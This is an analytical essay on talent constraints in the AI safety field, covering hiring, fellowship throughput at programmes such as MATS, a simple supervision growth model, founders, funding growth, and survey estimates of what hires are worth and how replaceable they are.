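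How long people take to learn about the field therefore matters a great deal. Some employers interviewed in 2026 thought a competent senior professional needed only weeks, and one described an outsider who had learned that quickly and greatly improved the organisation's work. A sceptic who had experience of running a small AI safety group replied that this was unlikely without a great deal of individual mentoring, and that people who believed it probably had low standards. If the employers are right, organisations could relieve much of the shortage by hiring outsiders and training them briefly. The sceptic's view implies that organisations must develop generalists over years, much as they develop researchers.

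One reader raised a similar objection to Zurek's claim that there are almost no pools of experienced fieldbuilders outside the community. Fieldbuilders bring people and organisations into a field, and the reader pointed out that environmental, labour and civil rights movements have done this for decades. The Sierra Club, an American environmental group, has chapters in every state. Zurek agreed that such people exist, but said that employers have no obvious place to look for them and cannot easily find them by job title.

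The post by Topaz and colleagues also announced the Generator Residency, a three-month programme for generalists run by the organisations Kairos and Constellation. Kairos later had ten vacancies in areas such as events and project work. Its staff therefore have direct experience of how hard such hiring is, but also a reason to encourage more people to apply.

### Researchers and advocates in governance

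In 2025, a member of a small American advocacy group compared the number of people doing research and advocacy at AI governance organisations, using the organisations' public websites and some help from LinkedIn. He found 202.5 FTEs in the United States doing research and 55.75 doing advocacy, such as briefing politicians and campaigning for laws. That is about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He left out government staff, most professors and everyone in technical research. He did not publish the list of organisations, so readers cannot easily check his classifications.

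He argued that the ratio should be reversed, because research changes what AI companies do only when someone uses it to persuade a government. Research is more useful when there are more advocates to use it, so by his reasoning another advocate helps more than another researcher when advocates are few. Many of the congressional offices he had visited lacked basic knowledge of AI safety, and explaining it to them required no new research.

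Suppose a 1% increase in advocates would improve results as much as a 1% increase in researchers. Since there are 55.75 advocates and 202.5 researchers, one extra advocate would then add about 3.6 times as much as one extra researcher. For the two to be equally valuable, a 1% increase in researchers would have to do 3.6 times as much good as a 1% increase in advocates. The author also allowed for researchers who do some advocacy. If they spend a tenth of their time on it and are half as effective as professionals, the ratio falls to about 180 to 65, or 2.8.

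One reply is that research is still important because the field does not yet have good enough policies to advocate. Another is that people may know little about how effective advocates are. A grantmaker, responding to the complaint that few funders had ever worked in advocacy, told Zurek that such experience teaches less than people think, because political results are slow and hard to attribute, and advocates themselves disagree about what works. If so, estimates of an advocate's marginal value are very uncertain, but so are estimates for a governance researcher whose work is supposed to influence policy through advocates.

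Even if the field needs more advocates, it may not lack people who could do the work. The author's group had ten staff, and he expected most or all of them to need jobs in other fields soon because the main donors had refused to fund it. By Todd's definition, a lack of money to pay experienced advocates who are available is a funding constraint, and training more advocates would not help until a donor was willing to pay them.

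### Scarce people or poor matching

Much of this evidence comes from a few connected organisations. Zurek warned that her review depended heavily on MATS and its co-author Ryan Kidd, and on Coefficient Giving for the section on grantmakers. She thought Coefficient Giving probably supplied well over half of all philanthropic money for AI safety. It funds MATS, and MATS supplies many of the people its interviewees hire, so similar statements from these organisations do not independently confirm each other. Organisations that fill their posts easily also have less reason to write about hiring, so published accounts probably overstate how common hiring difficulties are.

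*A Complete Overview of Our AI Safety Talent Pipelines (+ Interactive Visual!)* presents a rival explanation, an "employment marketplace failure" in which skilled people who want to work do not find the organisations that could use them. Interviews with employers can hardly rule this out. Suppose two organisations each have a vacancy. One has seen no suitable candidate, while the other has rejected a suitable person because nobody it trusted could vouch for them. Both will tell an interviewer that they cannot find anyone, but training more people would help only the first.

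Vacancy statistics could distinguish the two cases, but nobody publishes them for the whole field. They would need to show how many posts of each type are open, how long they stay open, how many applicants meet the requirements and how many turn down an offer. Tracking rejected finalists would also help. If most of them do well in similar jobs elsewhere within a year or two, employers are overlooking people they could have hired.

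## How fast the field can take people in

In *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, Zurek expected 2,000–2,500 people to complete research fellowships in 2026. Organisers of training programmes expected about 300 more people to complete some seven programmes for other roles, such as operations and communications. McAleese had counted about 1,100 FTEs in the whole field the previous September, so the research fellows alone would be roughly twice that number. Whether the field can absorb them depends on how many jobs it adds each year, which depends on how many newcomers its senior staff can supervise.

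### Fellows and new jobs

Multiplying the headcount by a growth rate gives a rough number of new jobs. Technical staff grew by 21% a year on McAleese's fitted curve. Ryan Kidd, who co-directs MATS, put the growth in "deployed research talent" at 25% in *AI safety undervalues founders* (2025). On 1,100 FTEs, these rates come to about 230 and 275 net new jobs a year, or one job for every 7 to 11 research fellows.

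The ratio depends heavily on the inputs. The table shows the number of research fellows per net new job across the range of growth rates that McAleese's technical data can support. The last column assumes a field of 3,000 people, in line with 80,000 Hours' estimate of a "few thousand".

| Net growth per year | Field of 1,100 FTEs | Field of 3,000 FTEs |
|---|---|---|
| 16% | 11–14 | 4–5 |
| 21% | 9–11 | 3–4 |
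| 25% | 7–9 | about 3 |
| 45% | 4–5 | 1.5–2 |

Even with the right inputs, the ratio would only roughly indicate how hard it is for a fellow to find work. Some people do several fellowships and are counted each time. Christopher Clay reviewed the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships for *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* and found that 12.4% had done another fellowship before and 11.1% did one afterwards. Leaving out those who had done one before would reduce 2,000–2,500 fellows to about 1,750–2,190 people. Clay thought people were less likely to list junior programmes on LinkedIn, so the true overlap is probably larger.

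Many fellows are also not looking for a job straight away. A reader of *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* (2026) pointed out that the programmes range from part-time and unpaid to full-time and paid. Even at MATS, one of the most competitive, about a fifth of fellows have not finished a bachelor's degree.

Net growth doesn't count the jobs that open when people leave. If a tenth of the field leaves each year, another 110 posts become vacant, bringing the total to 340–385, or one for every five to seven fellows. Academic groups and other employers missing from McAleese's count also hire, but fellows compete for all these posts with people who never did a fellowship.

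Alumni outcomes suggest that the field adds more jobs than this calculation implies. Clay's preliminary result, which he called directional, was that about 80% of the alumni in his data worked in AI safety. If the same were true of all 2,000–2,500 fellows, 1,600–2,000 would be working in the field afterwards, six to nine times the estimated number of net new jobs. Part of the gap probably comes from Clay's method. He judged by eye who worked in AI safety, used AI tools to extract some of the data, and covered only programmes he thought could lead directly to a job.

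But McAleese's headcount may also be too low. MATS reports that 446 people took part in its first four years and that about 80% of alumni work in AI safety or security, which comes to about 357 people. If the same share of the 429 alumni of other programmes in Clay's data work in the field, the total is about 700, before removing people who attended both MATS and another programme. That would be almost two-thirds of McAleese's 1,100 FTEs, even though several of the programmes are small and Clay did not find all their alumni. This share seems too high for a field that also employs many people who never did a fellowship.

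### Applicants and places

Kidd published two conflicting versions of his growth figures. In the Effective Altruism Forum version, applications from prospective MATS mentors grow 2.2 times a year and applications from prospective fellows grow 1.8 times. A copy of the LessWrong version from November 2025 gives 1.5 times for mentors and says only that applications from fellows were growing even faster. He may have updated only one version. The discrepancy matters because it changes which group's applications are growing faster. Both versions say that deployed research talent grows 1.25 times a year, but neither explains whether this means MATS alumni or the whole field.

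If applications grow 1.8 times a year and deployed researchers 1.25 times, the number of applicants per deployed researcher triples in three years. By Kidd's account, MATS admissions did become much more competitive for a while, with the acceptance rate falling from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025. With about 100 fellows in a cohort, 4.3% implies roughly 2,300 applicants. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* gives 2,203 applicants and 126 offers for summer 2026, an acceptance rate of 5.7%. Unless MATS changed how it counts applicants, their number did not grow between those two summers. About 26% of the 2026 applicants had applied before, according to MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?*, so a rise in applications partly reflects people reapplying.

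Other programmes are at least as selective. Zurek found acceptance rates below 3% at many fellowships. Pivotal, which runs a nine-week research fellowship in London, says it accepts about 3% of applicants and that similar programmes accept 1–5%.

The MATS figures also show how many more people a programme could take without lowering its standards. In summer 2026, an AI model passed 1,991 applicants at the first screening, and 804 of them reached the last stage after a second round of AI-graded scoring. Mentors then ranked 189 of those, and MATS made offers to 126 and put the other 63 on a waiting list. MATS could therefore have grown by half before it ran out of people its mentors had ranked. Mentors might have ranked more people if they had had more places to fill, and the automated scoring may have removed some good candidates. But mentors were clearly not ready to take all of the 2,077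 people who did not receive an offer.

Zurek reported that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* proposes that programmes refer applicants they narrowly reject directly to each other, which could fill these places with little extra effort. It also says that organisations probably wouldn't trust each other's judgement enough, and that applicants tailor their applications to each programme.

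Willing mentors are not obviously scarce either, at least for short projects. MATS accepted every prospective mentor in summer 2022 but only 27% for winter 2026. It now places about 120 fellows with about 100 mentors for about three months, an average of little more than one fellow per mentor. An employer has to supervise a new hire for much longer.

### A simple model of supervision

A simple model shows how the shortage of supervisors that MATS found in its interviews could limit the growth of the whole field. The model is only an illustration, because nobody has measured its inputs.

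Suppose that each senior researcher supervises *k* juniors. Training takes *T* years, after which a fraction *p* of the juniors become seniors and the rest leave. Each year about 1/*T* of the juniors finish, so before any seniors leave, their number grows by about

growth per year ≈ *p* × *k* / *T*

If each senior trains three juniors, training takes four years and 30% of juniors become senior, the number of seniors grows by 0.3 × 3 / 4 = 22.5% a year. Every new senior takes on three juniors, so the number of juniors grows at the same rate.

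The formula somewhat overestimates growth because the juniors who finish this year started four years ago, when the field was smaller. Over those four years each senior produces 3 × 0.3 = 0.9 new seniors, so one senior becomes 1.9. The annual growth rate is therefore 1.9^(1/4) − 1, or 17.4%. The table shows the effect of changing one input at a time.

| Change | Simple formula | Allowing for the delay |
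|---|---|---|
| None (*k* = 3, *p* = 0.3, *T* = 4) | 22.5% | 17.4% |
| Four juniors per senior | 30% | 21.8% |
| 40% become senior | 30% | 21.8% |
| Three years of training | 30% | 23.9% |
| Six juniors per senior | 45% | 29.4% |
| 60% become senior | 45% | 29.4% |
| Two years of training | 45% | 37.8% |

Shorter training raises growth most, because new seniors start supervising earlier and growth compounds. Hiring established researchers from other fields has a similar effect, since they may need only a short introduction before supervising others. Under the simple formula, recruiting one outside senior a year for every ten already in the field would raise growth by ten percentage points, while losing a tenth of seniors each year would lower it from 22.5% to 12.5%.

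Larger teams might also speed up growth. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*, a podcast interview from around the start of 2026, Kidd described people at OpenAI who managed 10 to 20 others, and one person on Anthropic's alignment science team who managed 18. With ten juniors per senior and the other inputs unchanged, growth would be 41% a year after allowing for the delay. But each junior would get less attention from their supervisor. If only 9% of juniors became seniors instead of 30%, growth would fall back to 17.4%.

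Kidd said in the same interview that fast-growing teams ask whether a candidate is good enough to justify the extra management and whether they can soon manage others. In the model's terms, these teams are selecting for a high *p* and a short *T*. This makes sense for each team, but it leaves promising people who learn more slowly without an employer.

The 22.5% figure falls within the observed 21–25%, but this is not evidence that supervision determines how fast the field grows. Many other inputs give the same result, such as six juniors per senior and eight years of training.

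### How large the field should become

Kidd's post considers what it would take to make the field 10 to 100 times larger in eight years. Tenfold growth would require the field to grow 33% a year, and hundredfold growth 78%. At 25% a year, the field would grow about sixfold, from 1,100 to 6,600 FTEs, compared with 11,000 for tenfold growth and 110,000 for hundredfold growth.

In the supervision model with four years of training, tenfold growth in eight years requires each senior to produce about 2.2 new seniors every four years, compared with 0.9 in the first example. Hundredfold growth requires nine. A senior with three juniors can produce at most three, so hundredfold growth would require much larger teams, much shorter training or mass recruitment of experienced people from outside the field.

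Kidd didn't explain why the field should grow by these amounts. He pointed out that frontier AI companies had been growing by a factor of two to three each year and argued that it was bad for safety work to fall behind. This is a reason for faster growth, but we can't derive a target from it without knowing how much safety work each additional AI developer requires.

An earlier target came from the founder of Apollo Research, then a new AI safety organisation. In 2023 he reasoned that making AI safe might be about as hard as the Manhattan Project, which involved 130,000 people, or the Apollo programme, which involved 400,000. He assumed that 100–500 people were working on AI safety full time, so the field would have to grow about a thousandfold. If transformative AI arrived around 2040, as one forecast had it, the field would need to grow tenfold every five years. He expected it by 2033 or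 earlier and preferred tenfold growth every two years. At that rate the field would have had 1,000–5,000 people by 2025, when McAleese counted 604 technical FTEs.

McAleese's own minimum of a few thousand is much lower. Growing at 25% a year, a field of 1,100 people would reach 3,000 in about four and a half years. McAleese and the founder of Apollo Research both reasoned from past projects that may not resemble AI safety, so their figures are weak evidence for any particular field size. The case for growth depends more on whether the next few hundred people would do useful work.

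### Growth and quality

Some critics fear that faster growth would lower the quality of the field. Kidd replied that programmes and funders can keep their standards high however many people apply, and that most able people do not yet work on AI safety. He also expected a larger field to achieve more even if the average researcher became weaker. For example, 200 researchers producing 0.8 units of work each achieve more than 100 producing one unit each, provided the weaker ones do not take up too much of the better researchers' time.

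A critic with long experience assessing grant applications answered that growth makes selection less reliable. As more people want to get in, more of them learn what the assessors reward, and some rejected applicants press the field to lower its standards. He compared this pressure to the pressure on elite universities to admit more students and give higher grades. Kidd said he had felt little such pressure at MATS.

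They also disagreed about whether the quality of MATS fellows had already fallen. The critic thought the median had declined over several cohorts and claimed that half the participants could not really explain why AI might be an existential risk. Kidd rejected this and said mentors' ratings, coding scores and job placements had all improved. The critic replied that ratings might have risen because more mentors now wanted little beyond machine learning skill. A participant in both the fourth and eighth cohorts found fewer outstanding people in the later one, but also fewer very weak ones, and thought most were seriously concerned about existential risk.

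Much of the dispute is about which abilities the field needs. MATS now selects mainly for people who can run experiments, and it has probably improved by that measure. If the field lacks people who can judge which experiments are worth running, larger cohorts chosen this way will do little to help. Kidd acknowledged that the share of strong connectors seemed to have fallen, but he thought their number had generally grown with the programme.

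### Whether the field needs more founders

Starting new organisations is one way to create jobs when existing ones cannot grow fast enough. The founder of Apollo Research argued for this in 2023, though he thought it was usually wiser to join an existing organisation. His hiring round had attracted many more good candidates than he could employ. He guessed the field had 2 to 20 times as many capable people as jobs. The lower figure covered people who could contribute within a month, and the upper figure included those who would need up to half a year and a decent mentor.

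He thought that funders would lose little even if more than half of the new organisations failed, because many of the staff would otherwise not be working on AI safety and could join another organisation afterwards. He suggested paying teams of up to five people $100,000–300,000 per person to do research for about a year, so a full team would cost at most $1.5 million.

He answered the objection that mentors were the real shortage by saying that many fairly junior people could already mentor others and that capable mentors at large companies often supervised few newcomers. A new organisation helps most in these two cases. In the supervision model, having junior people mentor sooner shortens training, and giving capable mentors more newcomers increases the number of juniors per senior. If a founder leaves behind as many juniors as the new organisation takes on, the field gains no capacity.

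In 2025, Kidd argued that founders and training programmes were the main constraint on rapid growth. He thought that researchers had higher status and often better pay than founders, which discouraged people from starting organisations. He also thought that grantmakers had sometimes deliberately slowed the growth of young organisations. He noted that he had a conflict of interest, as a founder himself, and less evidence than he would have liked.

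It would take many new organisations to make a large difference. McAleese's 2025 tables have 116 entries averaging 9.5 FTEs, so 24 to 29 new organisations of that size would add as many jobs as the whole field now gains in a year. Zurek guessed that the number founded each year is in the low tens, that fewer survive and perhaps only a few have much effect. She also thought there might be enough potential founders but too little support for them.

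The main objection is that founding requires judgement that most newcomers lack. A junior researcher in an established team can rely on a supervisor to choose the problem, but a founder has to choose it alone, often with no clear sign of whether the choice was right. One reader of Kidd's post could hardly think of a successful AI safety organisation without at least one highly experienced co-founder, and advised people to gain experience before starting anything. Another asked whether Apollo Research had started with such a co-founder.

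The critic of MATS's selection also argued that an AI safety organisation can continue for as long as it satisfies its funders, whereas a company that sells something useless eventually runs out of customers. He feared that most of the young people the field encouraged to become founders would end up selling training environments to AI companies, which he thought probably did harm. Kidd knew of only two such companies that had come out of AI safety, compared with about 150 organisations that he thought helped. The critic replied that the business had only recently become profitable and that he expected many more such companies within a year or two.

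He also argued that someone who simply wants the field to grow could join Anthropic, Google DeepMind or the non-profit FAR.AI, which can take in many people. Kidd thought a great founder would do more by starting a research organisation or training programme. He may be right about great founders, but this is little help to a typical newcomer, who cannot yet know whether they are one. The objection is weaker for experienced researchers who supervise few people now and could direct their own team.

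### New programmes and money in 2026

Training capacity has grown quickly this year. MATS planned to raise its winter and summer cohorts from 100 to 120 fellows each and add its first autumn cohort, scheduled to start on 28 September with a new track for founders and fieldbuilders. If the autumn cohort is as large as the others, MATS will have trained 360 people in 2026, 80% more than two cohorts of 100. OpenAI scheduled a pilot *Safety Fellowship* for external researchers, to start on 14 September. These programmes increase the number of people looking for work before they increase the number who can supervise. MATS's planned residency of one to two years could do more to develop supervisors, because fellows would have much longer to learn to work independently.

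Some employers are growing far faster than the field. Around the start of the year, Kidd said that Anthropic's alignment science team was tripling each year and FAR.AI was doubling. A team of 30 that triples adds 60 people, about a quarter of the field's estimated net new jobs if it hires none of them from other safety organisations. Grantmakers have expanded too. Zurek said that Longview Philanthropy had gone from four grantmakers to ten in a year and that Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team had tripled. She guessed that they could not grow much faster without losing quality.

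Funding is growing quickly too. Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants are projected to rise by $600 million in 2026, enough to employ 2,000 people for a year at $300,000 each. Even if half of the increase went to computing and other costs, the rest would pay for about four times as many people as the field adds in a year at its recent rate.

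## What employers say a hire is worth, and who would have been hired instead

Employers who have more money than suitable candidates should be willing to give up a large sum to keep a good hire. Surveys in 2017, 2018 and 2024 asked leaders what sum would make them indifferent between the money and the person. A director who would rather keep a researcher than receive $400,000, but would give the researcher up for $600,000, might answer $500,000. The respondents mostly led effective altruism organisations, only some of which worked on AI safety.

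### The 2017 and 2018 surveys

For *What are the most important talent gaps in the effective altruism community?* (2017), 80,000 Hours asked leaders at 17 organisations to imagine a typical recent hire "not having been available for you or anyone to hire" for another three years, and to name the sum that would have made up for it. The organisations included Open Philanthropy and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which worked on technical AI safety. For *What skills or experience are most needed within professional effective altruism* (2018), 80,000 Hours instead asked leaders to imagine a recent hire "having to stop working for you or anyone for the next 3 years". Typical junior posts in 2018 were research assistant and web developer, and typical senior posts were director of research and chief executive.

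| Hire and year | Answers | 10th percentile | Median | Mean | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junior, 2017 | 23 | $30,000 | $250,000 | $1.3 million | $1 million |
| Junior, 2018 | 26 | $60,000 | $450,000 | $1.05 million | $3.2 million |
| Senior, 2017 | 24 | $500,000 | $1 million | $8.2 million | $19 million |
| Senior, 2018 | 27 | $380,000 | $3 million | $7.4 million | $20 million |

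Most answers are far above a salary, but they vary widely. In 2018, the 90th percentile was more than fifty times the 10th for both junior and senior hires. A few very high answers raise the means so much that the 2017 mean for junior hires is above the 90th percentile. The original 2017 article gave slightly lower means, $1.2 million for junior hires and $7.6 million for senior hires, and leaving out a single answer reduced the senior mean to $3.6 million. 80,000 Hours called the two years' results very similar, although the median for senior hires tripled. The 2018 wording may explain part of the rise, since losing a trained colleague probably seems worse than having hired that person three years later. Some respondents had also seen the 2017 results, which may have influenced their answers.

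Respondents to the 2018 survey also estimated how much Open Philanthropy should pay to add someone to the community who could get a technical safety job at OpenAI, DeepMind or MIRI. The median of 18 answers was $2.5 million, with a 10th percentile of $350,000 and a 90th of $8.2 million. The answers depend on what respondents thought Open Philanthropy would otherwise have done with the money. Some may have assumed it would come out of that year's grants for the long-term future, and others that it would come out of the least valuable grant decades later. If the later grant does a tenth as much good per dollar, using it as the comparison makes the same researcher worth ten times as much money.

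A hire could be worth millions of dollars. 80,000 Hours' *Why do some organisations say their recent hires are worth so much?* (2019) uses the example of GiveWell, a charity evaluator that had about 25 staff and directed around $100 million a year to the charities it recommended. If a new researcher made those recommendations 3% more effective, the improvement would be worth $3 million a year. Subtracting $100,000 a year for salary and $1 million a year for managers' time leaves $1.9 million a year, or $5.7 million over three years.

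But a high figure can also mean that an organisation has little use for more money. Suppose a hire does as much good as $300,000 spent on the best available projects. An organisation that can already raise whatever it needs might get only ten cents' worth of good from each extra dollar, so it would ask for $3 million. Its leader's answer would have stayed near $300,000 if they had imagined passing the money on to a poorer organisation, but the question did not suggest this.

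Other answers from 2017 show a milder preference for people over money. The median leader expected the organisation to do 28% more good if its funding doubled for three years, and 40% more if its pool of suitable applicants doubled.

80,000 Hours thought that mistakes had probably inflated the dollar figures. Most leaders seemed to have answered after a couple of minutes' thought. They could easily picture losing a colleague, but not all the ways they would adapt or all the uses they might find for several million dollars. They also had reasons to think highly of their own staff. But a leader may also undervalue a junior hire by forgetting that the person can become a manager and make room for more people. 80,000 Hours advised against relying on the precise amounts in career decisions.

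### Why the employers did not hire faster

Readers of the 2018 results wondered why organisations that valued their staff so highly were growing slowly and turning away people who looked qualified. 80,000 Hours replied that the leaders had valued people they had already found, trained and learned to trust. An employer who opens a new vacancy still has to do all of that, and may end up with someone unsuitable.

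For example, suppose a successful junior hire is worth $450,000 over three years, but only two in five hires succeed. Each failure costs $50,000 of managers' time, and the search costs another $100,000. The expected value of opening the vacancy is then

0.4 × $450,000 − 0.6 × $50,000 − $100,000 = $50,000

A manager with a better use for their time should not recruit, even though losing the last successful hire would cost $450,000.

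The organisations were also small, mostly with fewer than 30 staff, and could take in only a few people at a time. Together they had hired roughly 30 to 50 people over the previous year. An employer that hires two people a year gains a lot from finding better candidates, but little from having more good ones to choose from.

Raising pay would have been an expensive solution, because existing staff would need a rise too. One respondent to the 2017 survey guessed that raising salaries by 50% would increase hiring by about 10% and total costs by about 30%. On that guess, an organisation that spends $3 million a year and hires ten people would pay an extra $900,000 a year for one more hire, almost as much as the median leader thought three years of a senior hire were worth.

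These replies explain the slow hiring, but they also make the survey figures less useful to job seekers. One critic with recruitment experience argued that every hidden burden of hiring is a reason to donate instead, because a donor takes up none of the managers' time. A member of 80,000 Hours answered that someone considering a job should subtract the time spent on recruitment, roughly one month for a senior colleague. If a senior month is worth five junior months, this reduces the value of a junior hire over three years by 5/36, or 14%.

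That answer assumed that leaders had already allowed for the time staff would keep spending on managing the hire. But 80,000 Hours acknowledged in its article on the survey that it did not get leaders to consider what else staff could do with their time. The correct reduction could therefore be much larger than 14%, especially for junior hires who need a lot of supervision.

### Three questions in 2024

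In 2024, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, surveyed 25 people at the Meta Coordination Forum, a meeting for leaders of organisations that build the effective altruism community. It asked them to imagine a typical hiring round and name the sum that would make up for hiring their second choice instead of their first, and then for not filling the post at all. It also asked how much money the whole community would need, for example in the hands of a major funder, to make up for missing out on a person with the same potential lifetime impact as a typical hire. The mean answers were:

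| What the money would make up for | Junior | Senior |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring the second choice instead of the first | $88,737 | $455,278 |
| Leaving the post empty | $272,222 | $1,450,000 |
| A similar person not joining the community | $2,037,500 | $7,308,333 |

The top row measures how much better the best candidate is than the runner-up. The middle row measures what the best candidate adds compared with hiring nobody. The bottom row covers a whole career, including later jobs with other employers. It is also measured in dollars held by a major funder, which can go to any organisation, while the other two rows use dollars that go to the respondent's own organisation. The means in the bottom row are close to the 2018 means for senior hires, but this is weak evidence that the value of staff was stable, because the 2018 question covered only three years.

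Answers to each question usually differed by a factor of 100 to 1,000, so the means are far above the typical answer. If three leaders answer $50,000, $100,000 and $1.5 million, the median is $100,000 but the mean is $550,000. Rethink Priorities preferred means because they reflect the total value of many hires. In this example, the three hires are worth $1.65 million together, or three times the mean. This reasoning is sound if the answers are accurate, but if the $1.5 million is a mistake, the mean is badly wrong while the median is hardly affected.

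Several respondents said they had felt rushed, because they had 30 minutes for the whole survey, which also covered topics such as spending and outreach. One suggested asking each question in several ways to see whether the answers agreed. Rethink Priorities replied that surveys over the years had worded the question differently and always produced high values. It suspected that if the values were misleading, this was more because respondents wanted to give socially acceptable answers than because they were confused.

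Many respondents also had an interest in the result, because they worked at organisations that try to bring people into the field. Rethink Priorities inferred from the bottom row that a project with even a 10% chance of bringing in one typical junior employee each year might justify a budget of $200,000.

One reader concluded that the respondents had overvalued recruits relative to money. On the published means, a career is worth as much as 23 junior posts or 16 senior ones, if the value of filling a post is only the difference in value between the first-choice and second-choice candidates. At three years per junior post and ten per senior post, a career would last 69 years in junior posts or 161 years in senior ones. Rethink Priorities replied that it had compared a career with the value of filling a post rather than leaving it empty, which gave a median ratio of about five. It added that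 people may do more valuable work later in their careers, or outside their jobs.

Even a ratio of five is hard to reconcile with what leaders said in 2018 about the timing of hires. The median leader thought one hire today was as good as two equally able hires in two years, which implies a discount rate of 41% a year. At that rate, if output stays constant, a whole career is worth only about 1.6 times its first three years. But 80,000 Hours had serious doubts about those answers, partly because some leaders had no use for a second person with the same skills.

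The reader also argued that, except in a few senior posts, the employer would usually have hired a less qualified candidate instead. Whether we should count only the difference between the two candidates depends on what the other one goes on to do.

### What happens to the runner-up

80,000 Hours introduced many people to replaceability with the example of a surgeon who performs 100 life-saving operations. Another surgeon would probably have done most of them, so the first saves fewer than 100 extra lives. In its early days, the organisation sometimes suggested that people need only compare themselves with whoever would otherwise have taken the job, and that a worker's direct impact was typically near zero. It apologised for this in *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)* (2015), because it feared it had put people off jobs at high-impact organisations,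 including 80,000 Hours itself.

The simple view of replaceability is wrong in several ways. The employer might find nobody else at the same salary, or the runner-up might be much worse. Even an equally good runner-up who isn't hired can do useful work elsewhere. Some people have also used replaceability to excuse harmful jobs, arguing that someone else would do the same harm. But if the replacement would have done only half as much, the worker is still responsible for the other half.

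Suppose Anna and Ben apply to the same laboratory, where Anna would produce 100 units of useful work a year and Ben 70. The laboratory hires Anna, and Ben goes to a think tank, where he produces 60 units. The think tank would otherwise have hired Carla, who would have produced 45 units there. She instead takes a job at a small non-profit that would otherwise have gone unfilled, and produces 30.

With Anna: 100 + 60 + 30 = 190

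Without Anna: 70 + 45 + 0 = 115

Anna adds 75 units a year, although she is only 30 better than Ben in the job she took. The result changes if the chain ends sooner:

| What would happen to the others | Units Anna adds |
|---|---|
| Ben leaves the field when Anna gets the job | 30 |
| Ben replaces Carla, who leaves the field | 45 |
| Ben replaces Carla, who fills an empty post | 75 |
| Nobody but Anna could have done the job | 100 |

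As long as displaced candidates do no harm elsewhere, Anna adds at least her lead over Ben. If Ben and Carla could still do their current jobs without her, she adds at most her own 100 units. The top two rows of the 2024 survey therefore give a range of about $89,000 to $272,000 for what the best candidate adds by taking a junior post, and about $455,000 to $1.45 million for a senior one.

This helps settle the dispute over whether the respondents overvalued recruits. The reader divided the value of a career by the bottom of the range, while Rethink Priorities used the top. At the top, the means imply about 7.5 junior posts or five senior ones, which would take 22 and 50 years respectively on the reader's assumptions. That makes the value put on a junior recruit plausible, but the senior figure still seems too high unless leaders expected people to become much more productive.

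The chain is worth less to Anna if the others' priorities differ from hers. If Ben and Carla move to work that she considers half as important, the 45 extra units further down the chain count for 22.5, and she adds 52.5 in total. She should also subtract whatever good she would have done if she hadn't taken the job.

### When the chain is short

Koehler, Todd and colleagues (2020), in *Benjamin Todd on what the effective altruism community most needs*, discussed how to estimate the counterfactual share for real jobs, which depends partly on how employers respond to an extra candidate. When more people are willing to do a job, pay falls slightly and employers hire more of them, so one extra candidate adds between zero and one worker. Todd guessed that the average was about half. He expected it to be close to zero where the number of posts is fixed, as he believed it was for barristers in the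 UK, and close to one where a growing organisation hires everyone who meets its standard.

Todd put organisations limited by management time in the latter group, but they seem to belong there only if they have fewer good candidates than they can supervise. If an employer can supervise two newcomers and has ten suitable candidates, each person hired takes a place from someone else. This seems to be the usual situation for junior AI safety researchers, given that MATS found a shortage of supervisors. Koehler similarly objected that the displaced person may find no good post left. Todd replied that this person could take another job and donate part of the salary, but he accepted that if this did much less good, the person hired would be more replaceable.

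Senior researchers can be in the opposite situation. If a research manager's post would otherwise stay empty, the manager's whole output is additional. Hiring the manager may also make it possible to take on juniors who would otherwise have no supervisor. If the manager produces 100 units and three such juniors produce 30 each, the appointment adds 190 units, so the counterfactual share is 1.9 when measured against the manager's own output.

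The best applicant can be hard to replace even when many people apply. If ability is spread evenly from 0 to 100, the expected gap between the best two of *n* applicants is 100/(*n* + 1), about nine points with ten applicants and one point with 100. But if ability is heavy-tailed, the gap can stay large. In a Pareto distribution, a common model of heavy tails, the expected ratio between the two does not depend on the number of applicants. With a tail exponent of 2, the runner-up is on average two-thirds as good as the best applicant.

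Employers can see only part of these differences. If half of a candidate's apparent lead comes from errors in the assessment, an apparent lead of 30 units is a real lead of 15. Anna might then add much less than the laboratory expected when it chose her.

### A rough counterfactual share

Dividing the top row of the 2024 survey by the middle one gives the share of a hire's value that would be lost if the employer took its second choice:

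junior: $88,737 / $272,222 ≈ 0.33

senior: $455,278 / $1,450,000 ≈ 0.31

This is close to the 30% assumed by a calculator published in 2026, but the agreement means little because the survey is compatible with a wide range of shares. Both results are ratios of means, so the employers who gave the largest valuations dominate them. The median respondent valued filling a junior post at about five times the gap between candidates, and a senior post at about four times, which implies shares of 0.20 and 0.25.

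The share of a hire's value that is additional also depends on whether leaders subtracted the cost of employing someone. 80,000 Hours gives the example of a candidate who produces $150,000 of value a year and a runner-up who produces $110,000, each of whom takes up $100,000 of a manager's time. Before subtracting the manager's time, 27% of the first candidate's value is additional. After subtracting it, the candidates are worth $50,000 and $10,000, so 80% of the first candidate's net value is additional.

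When we multiply career length, productivity and counterfactual share, the counterfactual share should be a share of output. Suppose the junior hires in the 2024 survey each cost $150,000 in salary and managers' time, and leaders had already subtracted this from their valuations. The hires' average output would then be worth $422,222, and the counterfactual share would fall from 0.33 to 0.21.

The share is also higher if the post might otherwise have stayed empty. With a 25% chance of that, a share of 0.33 becomes 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.33, or about 0.5. The share rises further if the runner-up goes on to other useful work. Someone who works for eight years at 1.5 times average productivity adds the equivalent of 2.4 years of an average researcher's work if the share is 0.2, and six years if it is 0.5.

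A candidate can narrow this range by asking whether the organisation would otherwise appoint the runner-up, leave the post empty or advertise it again. A recruiter may be willing to say, and the answer is probably a better guide to that job than the average response from 25 people, most of whom do not run AI safety organisations.

### When several programmes claim the same person

Several parties can also claim full counterfactual credit for the same work. Suppose someone takes an introductory course, gets career advice and then completes a fellowship, and would not have become a researcher if any of the three had been missing. Each programme can truthfully claim it was necessary, but if they all count the whole career, their reports add up to three new researchers when the field has gained one.

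This can lead donors to spend too much. If the career is worth $100,000 and each programme costs $60,000, three donors who each look at one programme will all think they gain $40,000, but together they will spend $180,000 on a career worth $100,000.

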